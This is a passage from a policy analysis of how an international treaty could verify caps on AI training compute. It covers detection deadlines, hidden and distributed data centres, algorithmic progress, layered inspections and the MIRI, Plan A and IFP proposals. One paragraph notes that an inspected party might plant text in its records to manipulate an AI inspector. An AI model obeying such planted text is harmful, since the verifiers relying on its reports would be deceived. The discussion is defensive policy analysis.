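The deadline for detecting a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The glossary's estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. They assume that the state already has every factory it needs and has tested the process.

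The agency also sets a target probability for detecting events such as the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The target can be well below 100%. The glossary's example is a check on fresh reactor fuel with a 50% chance of finding gross defects.

### The same goal for compute

If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, the significant quantity is also 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run that size takes about 69 million chip-hours.

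If 300,000 H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, a number near the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China, together they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just under 10 days.

| Unaccounted H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
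| 10,000 | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 9½ months |

Monthly inspections would be far too infrequent to catch a 10-day run reliably. If inspectors arrive unannounced once a month on average, they have a 28% chance of coming during the run. For a chance of about 90%, they would have to visit every large site roughly every four days. Wasil and colleagues count a warning as early only if it comes before the cheat has gained a meaningful advantage, so a visit on the ninth day would hardly help.

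The verifier therefore needs equipment that records continuously, and somebody has to check the records within days. The recomputation check described earlier would expose a cheat too late to stop the run, because the verifier picks its sample some weeks after the work.

The required speed also depends on how the cheat gets the chips:

| Source of the chips | Delay before the run can start | Check that could give a timely warning |
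|---|---|---|
| Declared chips that switch to an undeclared job | Minutes | Continuous records, reviewed within days |
| Declared chips that move to a hidden site | Probably weeks if the building is ready, months if not | Monthly counts |
| Chips that nobody ever declared | None | Searches, informants and intelligence |

Monthly counts may be enough for chips that have to move, because somebody must transport, install and test them before the 10 days begin. If negotiators followed the nuclear convention, they would assume the hidden building already exists. Chips hidden before the agreement began are the greatest danger, because no later count would show them as missing.

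Nuclear inspectors also look for protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A developer could do the same with compute by saving a half-trained model and continuing its training later. A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents provides about 15 billion chip-hours a year. If the verifier can't account for 1% of them, 149 million chip-hours are unexplained, more than twice the significant quantity. The unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.5% to rule out one forbidden run a year. That is much stricter than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve in company audits. However, a cheat would find it hard to use hours scattered over thousands of machines.

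### What a hidden site would need

A site with 300,000 H100s would need about 400 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state might therefore power a large site without the public grid, and a verifier who watched only the grid would miss it.

Cooling is harder to disguise, at least at large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

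Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them. This conclusion rests on a single analysis, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

They also estimate how many chips could be in such places. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most, and would almost certainly be much smaller, since many of the untraced chips presumably belong to small firms that nobody has catalogued.

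Even a data center hidden underwater would leave some traces. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that a state could solve the power and cooling problems of such a site, but would find it much harder to make hands-on repairs and provide fast connections between chips. They expect heat sensors to miss a working site except in shallow, calm water, but think observers could spot the construction of its pressure vessels and the movements of cable-laying ships. They think a state would be more likely to hide a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of industrial site.

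### Training spread over many sites

A cheat could also divide the chips among sites too small for satellites to recognise. With fewer than 10,000 at each site, 300,000 chips would need more than 30 sites, which would have to keep exchanging model updates over connections much slower than those inside a data centre.

Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that run used proper AI chips in different places. Public experiments don't show what a determined state could do, but a thousandfold gap suggests that a forbidden run at frontier scale would still need large sites.

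The gap could narrow, and treaty drafters have begun to allow for this. MIRI's draft treaty requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated training across many clusters below that limit and concluded that it was feasible. The draft now also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run, which would also need five times as many sites.

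The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so the exact figures are uncertain. It is more certain that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites and that technicians would have to set up and maintain every one. MIRI relies on some of those technicians to report the network.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Better algorithms can also make a cap too high without any cheating. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

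> compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today / gᵗ

The table shows how the training compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today changes within two years. The last column gives the number of H100s that could do the training in 30 days.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 |
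| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 960 |

With a threefold reduction, the site needed shrinks within two years to roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, and with a sixfold reduction it shrinks well below that.

The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold in its own calculation and mentions an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It finds yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it has little data and calls the method quite unreliable. Twofold to sixfold seems the best range to plan for, though the rate could be higher.

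A small hidden cluster may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains depend on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP the improvement may have been only 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's large models, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. If progress depends on a few big discoveries, a cap could be low enough for years and then become far too high within months.

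Progress could also speed up while the number of chips stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that take over more and more AI research without any growth in compute or human staff, which is roughly what a cap on total chips would produce. In 49% of the simulations, progress keeps accelerating. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms become more efficient, and existing estimates of this differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of a limit that restricts those experiments.

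The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ on where the cap should start. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Another proposal bans runs above 10²⁵, and two ban runs above 10²⁷. If algorithms improved threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ after about four years. A lower cap therefore keeps such an ability out of reach for longer, but it also restricts more harmless work from the first day.

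A treaty could instead lower the cap every year by an agreed factor unless its members voted to keep it unchanged. A lower cap would give the verifier more to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the cap falls, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would still work. If the tracking succeeded, hidden sites could get no new chips, and their existing ones would gradually wear out.

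Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to make sure that people understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, so on this view a cap needs to last only until the defences are ready. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments on algorithms.

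### Six layers of verification

Since every check has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six. By a layer they mean a set of similar methods that could verify compliance from start to finish without the other layers:

1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps record the data moving between chips.
3. Sensors such as power meters, together with reruns of declared work, show whether the declarations account for all the computing.
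4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

The first three need years of engineering, and the authors expect that a determined state could get around them until that work is done. The other three could start much sooner, because they rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many people who build or maintain data centres and might also notice a violation.

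Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 94% if 287 people know, but 18% if 20 people know. A state could confine the work to a small group and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

Rewards could make people more willing to report. Wasil and colleagues point to the American SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million. A government that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the other members would have to fund the rewards. They would probably also have to offer the whistleblower and their family somewhere safe to live. Baker and colleagues want inspectors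 to meet employees regularly in person, because a state could block a telephone line or a website.

Those meetings could also serve as interviews. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another when inspectors question them separately. The parties would limit the questions in advance to protect secrets, but this would also make the answers easier to rehearse. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

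Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency that reveals its evidence may expose the person who supplied it, and other countries can't easily check a claim without the evidence. A small state would have to trust that the United States and China watch each other closely out of self-interest.

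### What several layers can detect together

The sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, also gives the chance that at least one of *k* independent layers detects a violation, if each has a chance *p* of detecting it. If they fail for different reasons, three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so three mediocre checks can be as useful as one very good one.

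Some verification methods share weaknesses. Network taps, power meters and reruns all depend on a list of declared sites, so a site missing from the list escapes all three. A host government may also control the building, the electricity records and the staff whom inspectors interview.

Suppose that in 20% of cases the cheater has found a weakness that defeats all three layers. If each layer still catches half of all violations overall, it must catch 62.5% of the remaining cases. The combined rate is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or about 76%. Adding more layers with the same weakness could not raise it above 80%. If the three layers always failed together, they would catch 50%, the same as one layer alone.

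Layers can also strengthen one another. A state that wants to defeat the security features in its chips needs engineers to find a flaw or alter the hardware, and any of them might reveal the effort. Baker and colleagues therefore argue for adding human sources even where technical checks work well.

Redundancy has to cover every route to a violation, because a cheat will choose the one with the weakest checks. If a verifier has a 99% chance of detecting an undeclared job at a declared site but only a 30% chance of detecting a hidden site, its chance of catching a cheat is about 30%, and more taps at the declared sites wouldn't raise it.

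Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest party in an inspection period, at least one will do so in 14% of periods. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the suspect cluster. Each step takes time, and there is little of it if a forbidden run lasts 10 days.

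### Three inspections or seven

No formula can determine how much risk the parties should accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet government also had to consider what the inspectors might learn.

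The dispute had little to do with detection rates, as a made-up example shows. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them a 6% chance of reaching a particular test site, and seven would give them 14%. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve those chances, but neither is close to certainty. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such visits.

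Negotiators of a compute limit could spend a long time arguing over whether to tolerate 1% or 2% of unexplained chip-hours. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the necessary detection rate follows from what a cheating government would gain and what it would lose if the deal collapsed. But each government has to estimate those values itself, and its estimates depend on how powerful it thinks the forbidden AI model would be.

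The parties could accept less certainty if the agreement only promised them warning. War on the Rocks considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. If one side hid a run and the other failed to detect it, the other would have less time to respond. If both expect any resulting lead to be short, they might accept a fairly high chance of missing such a run. But if either thinks a single undeclared run could give its rival a lasting advantage, even a 90% chance of detection may be too low.

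## What could start now, and what has to be built first?

An agreement meant only to give warning could start with chip counts, declarations and satellites, which already exist. A ban on large training runs needs much better evidence of what the chips are doing. Four proposals show how differently governments could deal with the lack of that evidence.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who verifies | First step |
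|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | A US–China-led coalition, plus each country's own intelligence | Find existing chips and bring them into monitored sites |
| Plan A (July 2026) | How capable AI may become | American and Chinese inspectors | Take joint control of new chips |
| Institute for Progress (August 2026) | Nothing yet; later, automated research past a danger threshold | Left open | Build and test the tools |
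| Declaration-only agreement | Nothing, but each side must report large runs | Mostly intelligence agencies | Agree on a threshold |

### The strictest proposal

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would have banned both runs. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

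The draft's registration rule, which covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, fits these thresholds fairly well. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a cluster too small to require registration could therefore evade the approval rule but would find it very hard to break the ban.

MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to verify, because many new algorithms need only a few chips and chip monitoring therefore can't enforce much of it. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers instead.

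The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. MIRI wants few members at the start so the council can change the rules quickly.

### A ceiling that rises

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would slow AI development without stopping it. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

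Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. The governments also trace existing chips and move them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies may still train and sell AI there, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.

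According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% of its chips, China would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

That decade must reflect how slowly 1.5% of China's AI chips could run all the experiments that a lasting lead requires, because they could finish a single large training run far sooner. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. Combined with Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, this suggests that 1.5% of China's stock would be on the order of 30,000 chips. If each matched an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. The estimate of a decade is much less certain than this arithmetic, because a few better algorithms could shorten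 the time considerably.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post, lists topics that need more research. It reports that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

Plan A and MIRI's draft differ on how long governments should try to hold AI back. Alexander expects any deal to come under strain, and points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better algorithms and chips would also make hidden projects easier. He therefore wants to use the time for safety research and finish within a decade or two, while MIRI would wait as long as that research takes. MIRI's approach is more cautious about AI, but it requires a treaty that can last longer.

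### Two proposals that limit nothing at first

IFP makes 23 recommendations that would prepare the United States for a limit without imposing one. One recommendation is to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous enough to trigger its plan for moving resources elsewhere. IFP wants each measure to cost little or still be useful if the danger never appears.

It also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months. In the best case, tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, along with other measures, might extend that lead to over two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time and more leverage in negotiations. But a Chinese government that has just lost access to more machines may be less willing to admit American inspectors.

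A declaration-only agreement would require less of both sides. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to look for undeclared runs, so the evidence would be weak at first. Still, the declarations would give both governments a record they could test when better tools arrive.

### What is ready

| Readiness | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Chip counts, seals, cameras, company reports, satellite images | They reveal little about what the chips compute |
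| Usable after pilots | Traffic monitors, power meters, recomputation of inference | Nobody has shown that they work together in a large data centre against a determined cheat |
| Still research | Cryptographic proofs of whole training runs, chips whose security both sides can check, AI inspectors | Too expensive, too easy to fool or not yet built |

IFP describes an AI inspector as a trusted AI system that reads the inspected party's secret records, reports only whether that party complied, and then has its memory wiped. The inspected party might plant text in the records to manipulate the system, so IFP expects a constant contest between attack and defence.

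Cryptographic proofs also remain a second choice for near-term use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes them as an alternative to reruns, "if and when they mature".

Power meters are closer to use. IFP says early evidence suggests that using their readings to distinguish types of computing work may be trivial when nobody disguises the work. It therefore wants prizes to reward methods that still work despite tampering.

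Published estimates of how long the tools will take range from one year to five. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a year would be enough to fit slow cables or devices that cap traffic. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the equipment in Plan A's whitesites. *Verification for International AI Governance* allows about five years for rules on computing in data centres. The estimates differ partly because they cover different tools. Slow cables are a crude measure, while a system that lets companies keep training under a limit has to identify what the chips are computing.

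All of them also depend on how many engineers take part. IFP estimates that "barely 50" people worldwide work on technical verification, and calls even that optimistic. With so few people, a first installation looks achievable in one to two years, but equipping every large data centre looks likely to take longer.

### What the work would cost

IFP gives the most detailed costs. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost over $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute per day in the first half of 2026.

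IFP also recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, which would have 184 staff and many duties besides verification. It cites the research organisation RAND, which estimates that a pilot data centre that protects model weights from theft would cost $37–50 million, and a larger version $277–345 million. Those figures are only a rough guide to the cost of a verifiable data centre, because the two kinds of site need different designs.

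Prizes are cheaper. IFP points to ZPrize, an industry-funded series of competitions that paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds improved 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. If FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, became 11.3 times as fast, its overhead would fall from at least 70-fold to about sixfold at best.

IFP's most ambitious proposal is a contest between teams that each control a small cluster, for instance under a megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run only inference, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. IFP admits that no contest could match what a state's best hackers would do. The contest would still produce real detection rates, which the field lacks. A consortium of government, companies and philanthropists would then build a complete verifiable data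 centre.

A production registry and building standards for network taps can't wait for these tests, because both are much harder to add later. Governments could start on them before agreeing on any limit.

### Why a pause today could mean switching data centres off

IFP writes that governments wanting a reliable international agreement now would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

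A verifier who can count chips but not check their use has to assume that every running chip could be part of a prohibited run. Suppose two governments want to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. Each could leave fewer than 96,000 H100s running without checks, which is under 6% of OpenAI's estimated fleet in 2025, and would have to turn off the rest. Even that would only delay a cheat, because a smaller fleet could finish the same run later.

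IFP makes this claim only about international agreements. Within one country, it thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a limit today.

Governments could also soften an international shutdown by fitting slow cables between groups of chips and letting data centres reopen for inference. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says the capacity to convert sites to inference-only use is partly in progress but needs more work. The claim is therefore convincing for a strict pause signed tomorrow between rivals. It would weaken considerably if engineers had a year to prepare and both sides accepted some risk of cheating through reinforcement learning, which slow cables hinder less.

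### The letter and the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

IFP interprets the letter as making three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. It notes that the letter doesn't specifically justify any of them. IFP thinks data support the first claim, though with much uncertainty, while the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

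Several company leaders have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. IFP names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly chief executive of Google DeepMind. The same companies are trying to automate AI research as fast as they can. Altman's target for a "true automated researcher" is March 2028, and in January 2026 Amodei thought that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. If Altman and Amodei are right, even Plan A's quick schedule for verification tools leaves almost no time to spare. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, forecasts slower progress, with AI performing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

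### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions verification or limits on compute.

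The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments may find it harder to agree on the substance. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

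In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Another meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. On 17 November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

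In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel first needs each government to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff. A declaration-only agreement on training runs would need the same three things, so the channel could help prepare for such an agreement even though it limits nothing. IFP would use the dialogue more directly, to discuss which verification tools each side would accept and whether the two governments or a third party should audit.

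Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Plan A assumes, more optimistically, that China would welcome a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments' accounts of the dialogue fit McGuire's view better, though a serious accident could make both reconsider.

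### The case against limits

Even a perfectly verified limit could delay medicines, other new technologies and economic growth. MIRI accepts that its treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. It also admits some risk that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, but thinks the current course carries a greater risk of doing so. It still considers the treaty worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is thousands of times smaller would reasonably reject the treaty.

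IFP replies that a narrower limit needn't slow innovation overall, since companies could move the restricted chips to customers and applications. This works only if verifiers can distinguish those uses from the restricted ones, because otherwise the limit becomes a broad one.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the US president could simply carry it out. Laboratories and data centres are private property, Congress controls laws and spending, and courts would hear the owners' claims. The objection is strong against a schedule of one or two years, because equipment that is ready on time is useless if inspectors have no legal right to install it. It is weaker against preparing now, since Congress could settle those rights before a crisis.

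### The case against building the tools early

Monitoring equipment can create risks before any agreement exists. IFP warns that some verification mechanisms would give hackers and disloyal employees more ways to attack a data centre. It therefore proposes building the verifiable pilot separately from the site with the strongest protection against theft. This separation is sensible for pilots, but under a treaty the most valuable models would need verification and strong protection against theft in the same building.

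Foreign governments may also distrust tools that the American government helped to develop. IFP would prefer to involve several countries or let them observe the work, but it considers speed more important. For a treaty with China this looks like a mistake, because developing a tool quickly doesn't save time if Beijing rejects it.

Some tools could also serve a repressive government. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* favours faster development of lie detectors, provided it is open enough that no single government can capture the technology. Baker and colleagues conclude the opposite. Their caution seems right, because openness doesn't stop a government from using a published method on its own citizens.

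Supporters of early work reply that waiting is riskier. IFP expects that if AI causes serious harm, frightened politicians will choose crude measures, such as a ban on data centres. Fourteen American states were already considering statewide moratoriums in 2026, and New York had paused permits for the largest new sites. The tools could also have other uses, such as letting companies prove to one another that none of them trains its models on dangerous virology data.

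*Verification for International AI Governance* adds that research now can lower the cost of a later agreement and reduce the security concerns about it. MIRI argues that even governments with no plans for a limit have reason to act soon, because the longer they wait, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread and the chip supply chain will loosen. Either would make a future agreement harder to verify.
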